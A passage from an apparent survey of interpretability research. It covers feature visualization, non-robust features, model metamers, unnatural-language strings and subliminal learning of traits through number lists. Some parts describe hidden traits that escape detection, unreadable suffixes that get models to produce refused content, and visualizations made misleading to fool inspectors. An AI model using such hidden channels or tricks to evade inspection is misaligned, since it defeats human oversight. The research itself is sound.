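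Useful non-robust features predict the label, so they must be present in the data. A generative prior that matched the distribution of photographs perfectly would therefore reproduce them at their natural strength. Under the formula from Zhou and colleagues, stronger versions would then become more common if they raise the unit's activation. But the same prior would mostly exclude patterns like Nakkiran's if they almost never occur in photographs.

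Real generators can easily fail to reproduce a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels without any visible loss of quality. Generative priors may therefore remove some useful non-robust features, but the relabelling experiment did not measure this because it involved no generator. Even if a generator reproduces such a pattern, viewers may attribute the whole activation to a convincing bird and overlook the faint texture that causes part of it.

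### Real patterns and artifacts

A pattern can predict labels reliably without being a property of the objects in the photographs. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a pattern can be an artifact, a third possibility that the debate had wrongly excluded by assuming that every pattern is either signal or noise. An artifact arises from an interaction between the world and the process used to observe it, and it can be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph gives information about the position and brightness of a light source, but its shape depends on the lens as well as the light.

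Buckner also describes a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave a cyclist a visual migraine. The jagged shape in the cyclist's vision predicted the forest perfectly but was not part of it. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example, in which a sum of smooth waves approximating a sudden jump overshoots near the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value there.

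A pattern can be invisible to people without being an artifact. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and can see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. These contrasts may explain why a mating display works. Buckner suggests that some non-robust features could be similar, and speculates that protein-folding networks may use real patterns too complex for people to grasp.

To distinguish the two, Buckner recommends classifying the features and tracing what produces them, checking whether different methods find the same ones, and testing whether intervening on a feature has the expected effects. Treating the migraine would not change the forest, for example. Comparing methods has so far given mixed results for non-robust features. Networks with different architectures learn many of the same ones, which suggests that they come from the data. But Li and colleagues' findings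 suggest that the training method also affects which ones a network learns.

Whether an explanation should include artifacts depends on its purpose. A biologist who uses a network to learn about birds would want to set artifacts aside. Someone inspecting the network for flaws needs to know about any artifact that affects its answers, because the network may fail when the conditions that produce the artifact change. An explanation that included only the real properties of birds would be less faithful for that purpose.

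### Whether ordinary inputs make the omission harmless

Defenders of priors can reply that visualizations are meant to explain how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs. An explanation loses little by leaving out adversarial static if nobody will ever show it to the network. This is a good reply for patterns like Nakkiran's, because a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about real photographs.

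It is less convincing for useful non-robust features, because the relabelling experiment tested the new networks on ordinary, unchanged photographs. The networks could score well above chance only if something they had learned from the faint changes also applied to those photographs. The experiment also depended on the first network being sensitive to the same changes. Non-robust features can therefore affect a standard network's responses in normal use, and an explanation of its ordinary behaviour may be incomplete without them.

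The score of 43.7% shows how well a new network can do with non-robust features when the visible content is misleading. It does not show what share of an ordinary network's answers are based on them, so it does not measure how incomplete the explanation would be. Other results from Ilyas and colleagues suggest that robust and non-robust features overlap a great deal. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.3% accuracy. A network trained to resist adversarial examples, which discourages it from using non-robust features, reached 90.8%. A network trained on images made to match a standard classifier's activations, like those that Li and colleagues used, reached 87.7%.

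Most photographs therefore seem to contain enough of both kinds of feature to identify the class. An explanation that shows only the visible features will often predict the network's answer correctly, which is one meaning of faithfulness. It may still be wrong about the cause, because the network could be using an invisible pattern even when a visible one would have led to the same answer. The gap of 4.5 percentage points between ordinary and attack-resistant training does not measure how much the network relies on invisible patterns, since resistant training also changes the network in other ways.

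The omission matters most when visible and invisible features point to different answers. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that this happens without any adversary. It identifies unmodified test images on which attack-resistant networks do better than standard ones, and presents causal evidence that non-robust features lead the standard networks to wrong answers. For such an image, an explanation based on the visible content would predict the correct answer when the network gives a wrong one, which is the kind of error people look for when they inspect a network for flaws.

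However, if faithfulness is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, an omission does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful. How much faithfulness is lost depends on how much the missing pattern changes the unit's activation on the inputs that matter. The accuracy figures above describe whole classifiers, and the units inside them may vary widely in how much they rely on non-robust patterns. To test one unit, a researcher could remove the non-robust content from ordinary photographs, keep the visible content the same and measure how far the activation falls. A small drop would support the natural-looking picture of that unit, while a large one would show that the picture leaves out much of what drives the unit in normal use.

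## Other evidence of responses people do not recognize

The relabelling experiment depended on adversarial changes to photographs. Other researchers have used different methods to find responses that people do not recognize, in both language models and image classifiers.

### Images that a network treats as the same

Two stimuli are metamers if they differ physically but look or sound the same to an observer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied this idea to networks. They took a natural image $x$ and searched for another image $x'$ that produces almost the same activations at a chosen stage of the network:

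$$\min_{x'} \frac{\|f_\ell(x') - f_\ell(x)\|}{\|f_\ell(x)\|}.$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations at stage $\ell$. The search started from white noise and used no prior. Each stage receives its input from the one before, so an image that matches at one stage also matches at all later stages. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if its activations matched those of $x$ far better than the activations of random pairs of photographs match each other, and if the network assigned both to the same class.

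People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. The experiments tested ten image networks in two groups of five, with 21 or 22 participants per group. One group had been trained on larger datasets than the standard ImageNet collection. Recognition declined with each successive network stage and was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results when people had to pick the spoken word from 793 options. Training a network without labels, or in a way that discourages it from relying on texture, made little difference at late stages.

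A simplified case shows how noise can pass for a dog. Suppose a stage only multiplies the image by a fixed matrix. Gradient descent from a noise image $x_0$ then ends at

$$x' = x_0 + P(x - x_0),$$

where $P$ keeps the parts of an image that affect the stage and discards the rest. The metamer takes those parts from the photograph, and everything else in it is still the original noise. A stage with 1,000 outputs can register changes in at most 1,000 independent directions, far fewer than an image has colour values. Real networks are not this simple, but their late stages also discard much of the input, and people evidently notice some of what they discard.

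A metamer therefore shows which changes to an image do not affect a stage's response, whereas activation maximization shows what excites a unit. "Responds to dogs" can still accurately describe how a unit behaves on photographs, even though some metamers of dogs look like noise. The same is true of the "bell pepper" label for an output that static also excites.

Feather and colleagues left out priors because priors can hide this kind of mismatch. To see how much one hides, they added a total variation penalty, which favors smooth images, and a constraint on pixel values to the search for metamers of AlexNet. Twenty participants recognized the resulting images more often than metamers made without these additions, but still much less often than natural images. Metamers from a network trained to resist adversarial examples were easier to recognize than AlexNet's, even without the penalty. This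 suggests that the smoothness prior hides part of the mismatch, and that changing the network removes more of it than the prior hides.

A generative prior may hide more of these responses. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched the codes of a generator trained on natural images, the same kind Nguyen and colleagues used. They looked for images that keep a class output nearly constant while changing the activations at an earlier stage as much as possible. For a standard ResNet50, the images became easier to interpret when the search changed the activations of deeper layers. The metamers of standard networks had suggested the opposite, that late stages treat unintelligible images as equivalent to photographs. But the generator may not be the reason for the difference, because Tausani and colleagues held only one class output steady, while Feather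 and colleagues matched a whole stage. Matching the same stage with and without the generator would test whether it is.

Much of the mismatch is specific to individual networks. Other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50, and across all the networks, people had the most trouble with metamers that other networks also failed to recognize. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) therefore matched several networks at once, switching from one to the next every ten steps. Late-stage metamers of single networks were still unrecognizable, but those that matched four convolutional networks together were recognizable and looked fairly natural, even though the method did not constrain images to look natural.

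The method did not work for every design. Metamers for a group of vision transformers were neither natural-looking nor recognizable, and those for attack-resistant transformers looked natural but scored poorly on recognition. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other classifiers and image-quality scores instead of human participants. Even so, the results for attack-resistant transformers are a reason not to judge an image by how natural it looks.

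### Confident answers from a few pixels

A classifier can also respond strongly to unaltered pixels that mean nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, call this overinterpretation. Starting with a full CIFAR-10 photograph, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the classifier's confidence least. They stopped when 5% of the pixels remained, which is about 51 in an image of this size, and tested the original classifiers on what was left:

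| Network | Full images | 5% of pixels, chosen this way | 5% of pixels, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people classified 100 of the reduced images and were right 19.2% of the time on average. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and people score about 94% on full CIFAR-10 images.

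The comparison favours the networks, because each network's confidence determined which pixels remained. People might do much better with 51 pixels chosen to help them. Still, the result shows that a classifier can reach its usual answer, with high confidence, from evidence that people can hardly use.

Carter and colleagues go further and argue that the pixels carry real statistical patterns in the data. New networks trained only on the reduced images reached 92% to 95% accuracy on reduced test images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the first network chose the pixels that supported its own answer, and that selection can reveal the answer. If it tended to keep pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could learn the labels from the positions alone. Training on randomly chosen pixels avoids this problem and gave 50% to 54% accuracy. A sparse scattering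 of pixels therefore carries substantial information about the class, but not nearly enough to explain the higher figures.

The chosen pixels also transferred poorly between existing networks. One ResNet18 classified its own reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. A network resistant to adversarial examples also overinterpreted its images, so such resistance does not prevent the problem.

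On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of only 9% of an image's pixels to reach at least 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the borders. For "pizza" they were mainly on the plate and the table, for "giant panda" they included bamboo, and for "traffic light" they were in the sky. People can easily name a plate or a patch of sky once they know where to look, so these examples are closer to the spurious context that DiffExplainer found than to an unrecognizable pattern.

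A natural-image constraint would probably affect the two kinds of evidence differently. A generator can draw bamboo or sky, but it would probably fill the gaps between 51 isolated pixels with a complete object, and a smoothness penalty would blur them. Carter and colleagues warn that methods biased towards human expectations could persuade users that a classifier that relies on such pixels works as intended, but they did not test a method of that kind.

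### Text that models can use and people find unreadable

Language models can extract information from strings that look like garbage. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, took a natural sentence $S$ and searched for a string $x$ from which models could recover it:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t),$$

where $M$ runs over two small language models and $t$ over tasks such as translating the string back into plain English. The search began with the shuffled words of the sentence and some added exclamation marks. At each step it used gradients to propose changes to single tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes, and kept the best candidate.

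Duan and colleagues then gave the strings to other models as background for questions in plain English. One set of questions concerned invented facts, which the models could not have memorized, and the other consisted of 100 easy arithmetic problems. These are the averages for five models that played no part in the search, including GPT-4o:

| Background text | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
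|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98% | 88% |
| Unnatural | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |

The strings are more than scrambled sentences, and their effect is not limited to the two models used in the search. It is less certain how hard they are for people to understand, because Duan and colleagues did not ask anyone to read them. Their string for a sentence about a rise in the share price of GoldMine Inc. still contains "stock", "20%" and "GoldMine", so a patient reader might guess the subject. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. If so, the models respond to ordinary words and differ from people mainly in how much irrelevant text they can filter out.

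A second experiment gives weaker support. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three models on 1,000 examples with unnatural instructions and normal answers. Their responses won 49.7% of comparisons on average against those of models trained on the natural instructions. But the models may have learned mostly from the answers. On one commonsense test, Llama-3-8B scored 58% after training with unnatural instructions, 57% with random tokens in their place, and 60% with no instructions.

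A search limited to fluent text would not return such strings. If a unit responds to a sentence and to its garbled version for the same reason, an explanation loses little by showing only the sentence. An inspector could still miss a security problem, because unreadable suffixes can lead models to produce content they were trained to refuse. Duan and colleagues did not compare searches with and without a fluency constraint.

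### Traits passed on through number sequences

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model on the remaining lists, and it often came to name that animal as its favourite.

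The original experiments found no transfer between models that had started training from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe the theory behind this condition, and a simplified version shows why a shared start helps. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights and that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that records how much each output on input $x$ changes with each weight. On an unrelated input, the outputs of teacher and student then differ by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

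$$\Delta_S = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top} J(x)\big]\,\Delta.$$

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^{\top}\Delta_S = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x \|J(x)\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about, unless the trait has no effect on those outputs. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different matrix $J'(x)$, and the overlap depends on the product of $J'(x)\Delta$ and $J(x)\Delta$, which can be positive or negative.

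Later work has turned the condition into a matter of degree. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small Pythia language models and compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers:

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
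| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the weakest of these effects occurs far too often to be chance. Transfer therefore does not strictly require shared initial weights, but the typical effect without them is tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability. When students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of its numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities can include one for the animal's name, so they are a less hidden channel.

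The transfer of a skill can also depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to ordinary instructions. In one setup, a student with the same base model as the teacher reached 59.8% accuracy at letter counting, a gain of 32.5 points. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

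Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute subliminal learning to a shift in activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. The direction affects both what a model says about animals and which numbers it generates, but its effect on numbers is partly specific to that model. This would explain why a different model learns so little from the numbers.

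Researchers have also disagreed about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that restricts each weight update to a few directions. The number of directions is called the rank. The paper found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when all the weights could change freely. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the most recent follow-up, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer declines steadily as the rank rises. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with unrestricted updates.

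Penalising larger updates and adding training examples also strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues conclude that transfer results from any constraint that favours simple changes, not from LoRA in particular. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in a small model with unrestricted updates.

Nief and colleagues also found that a student's hidden trait can depend on the opening instruction used in training. One student, trained under a standard opening instruction, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when that instruction was present. With a different instruction, the figure fell to 0.9%, below the untrained model's 8.9%. A test for hidden traits that used only the second instruction would miss the preference for wolves.

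The signal in the numbers is sometimes simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then drew new numbers independently with those frequencies. These artificial lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four models from another family, OLMo. A person could calculate the frequencies but could not tell that they stood for an elephant. Feng and colleagues studied a related setting, in which the teacher writes ordinary prose and a filter removes every mention of the trait. They report that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the trait by reading. The claim that people see no sign of the trait is therefore safest for the number lists.

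Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) come closest to testing a fluent-text constraint in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They searched for the instruction that best predicts a teacher's number lists. In theory, this is the teacher's own instruction, since it generated the lists. Their method, SALVE, first optimizes a soft prompt, then has the same model put it into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best predict the numbers.

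| Method | Prediction error on the numbers | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.523 | – |
| Token search (GCG) | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| The same search with a fluency penalty | 0.517 | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| The teacher's own instruction | 0.410 | – |

The fluency penalty made the text more readable but lost most of the fit, as a hand-written regularizer can do with an image. SALVE's text was even more fluent and fitted the numbers better than any of the unreadable strings, so in this case fluent text revealed the trait rather than hiding it.

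This case favoured fluent text, because an English sentence had created the trait. SALVE worked less reliably when Hu and colleagues biased the teacher by altering its activations directly. The phrase "a profound love for cats" correctly describes what the lists teach, but it does not identify the property of the numbers that conveys it, so people still cannot recognize that property in the lists.

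### Whether the gap grows with capability

If more capable networks rely more on unrecognizable patterns, natural-looking explanations will become less complete as AI advances. In a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger attributed a similar conjecture to Olah, one of the researchers behind *Feature Visualization*. In this conjecture, the simplest models are easy to interpret, while somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. Better models then have clearer concepts. Olah's example was InceptionV1, which is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Around human-level performance, models become harder to interpret again because their concepts, though still crisp, become "quite alien". Hubinger stressed that the post was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and added that this last decline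 might reflect only the limits of humans inspecting models unaided.

The opposing view is that capable systems converge. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with John Wentworth, the structure of the world favours certain concepts, such as "tree", so very different learners will arrive at them. The related Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. The two sides expect much the same thing up to human level but differ beyond it. Even if networks do converge, they could converge on concepts that they share with one another but not with people.

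Comparisons with biological vision give the conjecture some support, because they suggest that networks became better models of the visual cortex and then worse, a pattern that resembles Olah's curve. Work from 2014 showed that networks optimized for performance predict responses in the higher visual cortex of primates. Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues argue in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that such networks have since become worse models of the inferotemporal cortex, and they make a broader case in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025).

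But across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation, after correcting for multiple tests, between how well a network predicted brain responses and how easily people recognized its metamers. Recognition was also unrelated (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17) to how well the networks coped with unusual images such as line drawings, an ability that improves with larger training sets. In these networks, greater capability did not make metamers clearly easier or harder to recognize. Attack-resistant training made them considerably easier to recognize, which suggests that the training method matters more than capability.

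The metamers that Lukas and colleagues matched across several networks are evidence for convergence, at least among convolutional networks. People recognized what those networks had in common more easily than what was peculiar to each. If larger networks come to share more features, those features may mostly be ones that people also use. The transformers do not fit this pattern, and neither do the unnatural strings, which look like noise but work across many language models.

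The larger model also made better use of those strings. Llama-3-8B answered 63% of the questions about invented facts from unnatural text, and the 70-billion-parameter version answered 93%. But the larger model improved even more on text that was only shuffled, from 29% to 73%, so it may simply be better at reading through clutter, which people can do too.

The evidence from subliminal learning is also mixed. Tang and colleagues found that the transfer of a trait through numbers was weak early in a model's training and rose sharply later. However, larger models were not better at passing on a trait. When the receiving model was trained on full next-word probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to models up to 18 times its size but acquired little from any of them.

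None of this evidence tests the most important part of the conjecture, which concerns systems well beyond human ability. Most of it comes from image classifiers and small language models, and it measures similarity to brains, recognition of synthetic images or transfer between models. Experiments in which people interpret units from networks of different sizes test the conjecture more directly.

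## Whether synthesized images are processed like natural ones

A synthesized image can excite a unit as strongly as any photograph but through a different path in the network, as late-stage metamers do. Such an image shows something that excites the unit, but it may reveal little about how the network processes photographs.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check whether a network processes synthesized images like natural ones. They studied the class outputs of InceptionV1, because it is clear what those units should respond to, and visualized them with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They then fed the resulting images back into the network and recorded the activations in every layer. If the image for "cat" drives the "cat" output the way photographs of cats do, units that respond to paws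 or fur should be active for both.

They measured the similarity of two images in a layer by a rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest. Let $S_{\text{same}}$ be the average similarity between photographs of the same class, $S_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $S_{\text{vis}}$ the average between a visualization and photographs of its class. The normalized score for the layer is

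$$\frac{S_{\text{vis}} - S_{\text{diff}}}{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means the visualization for "cat" is no closer to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza is.

The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. That rise is weak evidence of similar processing, because the search had maximized the output at the end of the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but the low scores extended into the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization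 does not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion is broad for an experiment on one method, one network and ten classes, with ten visualizations of each. The low score may also partly reflect layout, because the correlation compares activations position by position, across 64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions in the largest layer. Photographs of cats usually have one cat near the middle, whereas visualizations often repeat eyes and fur across the whole image. A visualization could therefore activate the right channels in the wrong places and score badly. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much this matters.

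Another possible explanation is that any unfamiliar image would score badly. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which has none of them. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, so unfamiliar subject matter alone doesn't explain the result. But NINCO images are still photographs, with ordinary edges, shading and layout, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualizations may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. Even if that difference explains the low scores, it is a weak defense of the visualizations, because it means they show the network working outside its usual range.

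### What the score can miss

Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient. They imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. One of its units responds only to grass, but the unit's visualization shows a realistic cow in a field. This picture would activate the same units as photographs of cows, so it would pass the check, but anyone looking at it would mistake the unit for a cow detector.

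Photographs that strongly activate a unit automatically pass a check for whether images are processed like natural ones, so passing doesn't show whether a dataset example is good or misleading. Pictures from a diffusion model would probably score well too, regardless of what the model had added to them.

Whether a good picture needs to pass this test depends on its purpose. Photographs of birds often include branches, so a synthesized bird without one should score somewhat lower, but the picture is informative because it leaves the branch out. A moderately low score is therefore not a defect. A score near 0 in the layers that respond to object parts is harder to justify, because the bird alone should raise it.

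### What the two extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on feature visualization that no improvement in the search could remove. Suppose that a unit's activation always lies between 0 and 1, and that feature visualization perfectly finds the images with the lowest and highest activation and gives both values. The theorem concerns how well anyone could use this information to predict the unit's activation on other images.

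A guess midway between the lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the range. For most kinds of function, no other rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

A simple case has images that consist of a single number $x$ between 0 and 1. Consider two units with the activations

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x^{100}.$$

Both units' activations increase throughout, from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so the units have identical visualizations. But $g$ stays close to 0 for most of the way and is only 0.006 at $x = 0.95$. At $x = 0.9$, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is about 0.00003. Someone who knew only the two extremes could not tell whether a unit's activation at $x = 0.9$ was closer to its maximum or its minimum.

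The general proof also builds two functions with the same extremes. One stays at the minimum until halfway between the two extreme images and then climbs to the maximum. The other climbs at once and is already at the maximum by the halfway point $h$. For any prediction $p$,

$$|f_1(h) - f_2(h)| \le |f_1(h) - p| + |p - f_2(h)|.$$

The left side is the whole range, so the prediction must be wrong by at least half the range for one of the two functions. A neural network can reproduce both functions exactly because they consist of straight pieces, so knowing that a unit belongs to a neural network does not help.

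Geirhos and colleagues worked through increasingly strong assumptions about the function:

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can predict its exact value? | Can predict it approximately? | Can tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize its average error | No | No | No |
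| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

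The slope limit has to be very tight to help. In the one-number example, a limit of 1 allows only $f(x) = x$, but a limit of 2 allows both functions in the proof.

It may seem surprising that a weighted sum can defeat prediction. Take an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and compare

$$0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,(1 - x_2) \quad \text{with} \quad 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,(1 - x_2).$$

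Both sums are highest when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and lowest when the colours are swapped. But when both pixels are white, the first sum is 0.99 and the second is 0.01. The visualization shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker raises the sum, but not how much each pixel affects it.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a regularizer could solve this problem for weighted sums. In the earlier example of a unit with activation $3a + b$, equal penalties led the search to $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, which are the unit's sensitivities to its inputs. The regularizer makes the picture more informative about such a unit if it treats all inputs equally. But the units that researchers most want to explain are rarely simple weighted sums of pixels.

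### How much a worst case matters

One objection is that the theorem proves only that misleading units can exist, not how often training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, and that many similar functions would work equally well as counterexamples. They do not settle how common such functions are in networks trained on real data.

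The table makes the result look more relevant to image classifiers than it is. Its row on trained networks covers training on any data, and the proof uses data for which the awkward function is the right answer. Networks trained on photographs may seldom need to learn such a function. The theorem also measures a prediction by its largest error on any possible input, including static that nobody will show the network. A viewer could predict a unit's response to almost every photograph and still fail by this standard, so the theorem is compatible with experiments in which people use visualizations to predict activations better than chance.

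The theorem does show that an extreme cannot by itself reveal how a unit responds to ordinary images. A viewer who sees a perfect dog's head usually assumes that a less perfect one would produce a somewhat weaker response. This may be true of many units, but the visualization does not test it. Adding a handful of the most exciting photographs does not test it either, because two units can respond alike to those and differently to other images. Measuring the activation on many images, including some that excite the unit only weakly, tests the assumption directly.

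If the theory is a useful guide to real networks, people should find units that behave more linearly easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units from InceptionV1, using scores from an earlier experiment with people. People tended to understand a unit better when its gradient changed direction less over the first steps of the search (correlation −0.36 between the angle and the score). The relationship weakened when later steps were included, and a second measure of linearity showed no relationship (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

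They advise using visualizations for exploration, not for confirmation. The investigation of unit 143 followed this pattern. Synthesized images suggested dog fur, and real photographs then supported the idea. The advice matters even more when the inspector did not train the model, because someone with access to a model can make its visualizations misleading.

### Starting from a photograph

The layer check also gave researchers something to aim for. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and penalizes changes to the activations in an early layer:

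$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[ s(\tau(x)) - \lambda\, \big\| f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \big\| \Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, which the method applies to both images, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations in the chosen layer. The method uses no trained generator, and the result looks like the original photograph with the unit's preferred feature exaggerated.

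The layer where changes are penalized has a large effect on the picture. Penalizing changes to the pixels allows faint patterns to spread over the background. An image with stripes in two almost identical greys is closer, pixel by pixel, to a plain image in either grey than the two plain images are to each other. But early layers contain edge detectors that respond to the stripes, so a penalty there discourages such patterns. A penalty in a late layer allows too much change, and new objects appear across the image.

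To test the method on InceptionV1, the paper accentuated 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, each towards its own class. It then measured how well the activations of each accentuated image correlated with those of the photographs in its class, excluding the one it started from. On average, the accentuated images correlated more strongly with the photographs than the photographs did with one another. The paper calls these images "super-natural".

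Geirhos and colleagues had treated the similarity between photographs as the most a visualization could achieve, so it is worth asking how an altered image can exceed it. Suppose that a photograph's activations in some layer are the sum of a pattern that the whole class shares, with variance 1, and an unrelated pattern peculiar to that photograph, with variance 3. Two photographs then have a correlation of $1/4$, or 0.25. If the search doubles the shared pattern in one of them, its correlation with the others becomes

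$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{(4 + 3)(1 + 3)}} \approx 0.38.$$

A caricature can thus be closer to the members of a class than they are to each other. It isn't necessarily a better explanation than a photograph, because the pattern the members share may include background, such as the grass in pictures of cows.

An untouched photograph would already score about 1 on the normalized scale, so a good score is partly due to the starting point. With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the images drifted away from natural ones and behaved more like ordinary visualizations. A very strong penalty kept the early layers close to natural but gave worse scores in the later ones, and moderate values did best overall. The gain over plain photographs therefore comes from the search, and suggests that raising a class output, within limits, strengthens features that photographs of the class also activate.

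This evidence covers only photographs that already belonged to the class, and the method can mislead when they do not. The paper accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, although that output was among those the photograph inhibited most. The image changed substantially, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had seen something like a bus in the iguana. The paper proposes showing the changes only where a heat map, scaled using a large collection of photographs, indicates that the feature is present, but the explanation then depends on the heat map as well.

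The paper also used accentuation to diagnose errors. In one case, InceptionV1 classified a barber shop as a truck, and the accentuated image suggested that it had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. Covering the curtain and running the network again would test that diagnosis.

In one experiment, 298 people predicted which of two photographs would excite a unit. They were correct 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with dataset examples, and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports the advantage of accentuated images over dataset examples as significant, but the standard errors it gives are about 5 points, twice the size of the difference.

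### Matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from noise and adjusts the image to make its activations inside the network statistically similar to those produced by real reference images, rather than maximizing the activation. For a class output, the references are 50 random photographs of the class, and for a hidden unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most.

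For every channel in several layers, the method sorts the activations at all positions from smallest to largest. It does the same for each reference image and averages the sorted lists. If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest activation in the synthesized image and $r_{(k)}$ is the corresponding average, the search minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(z_{(k)} - r_{(k)}\big)^2,$$

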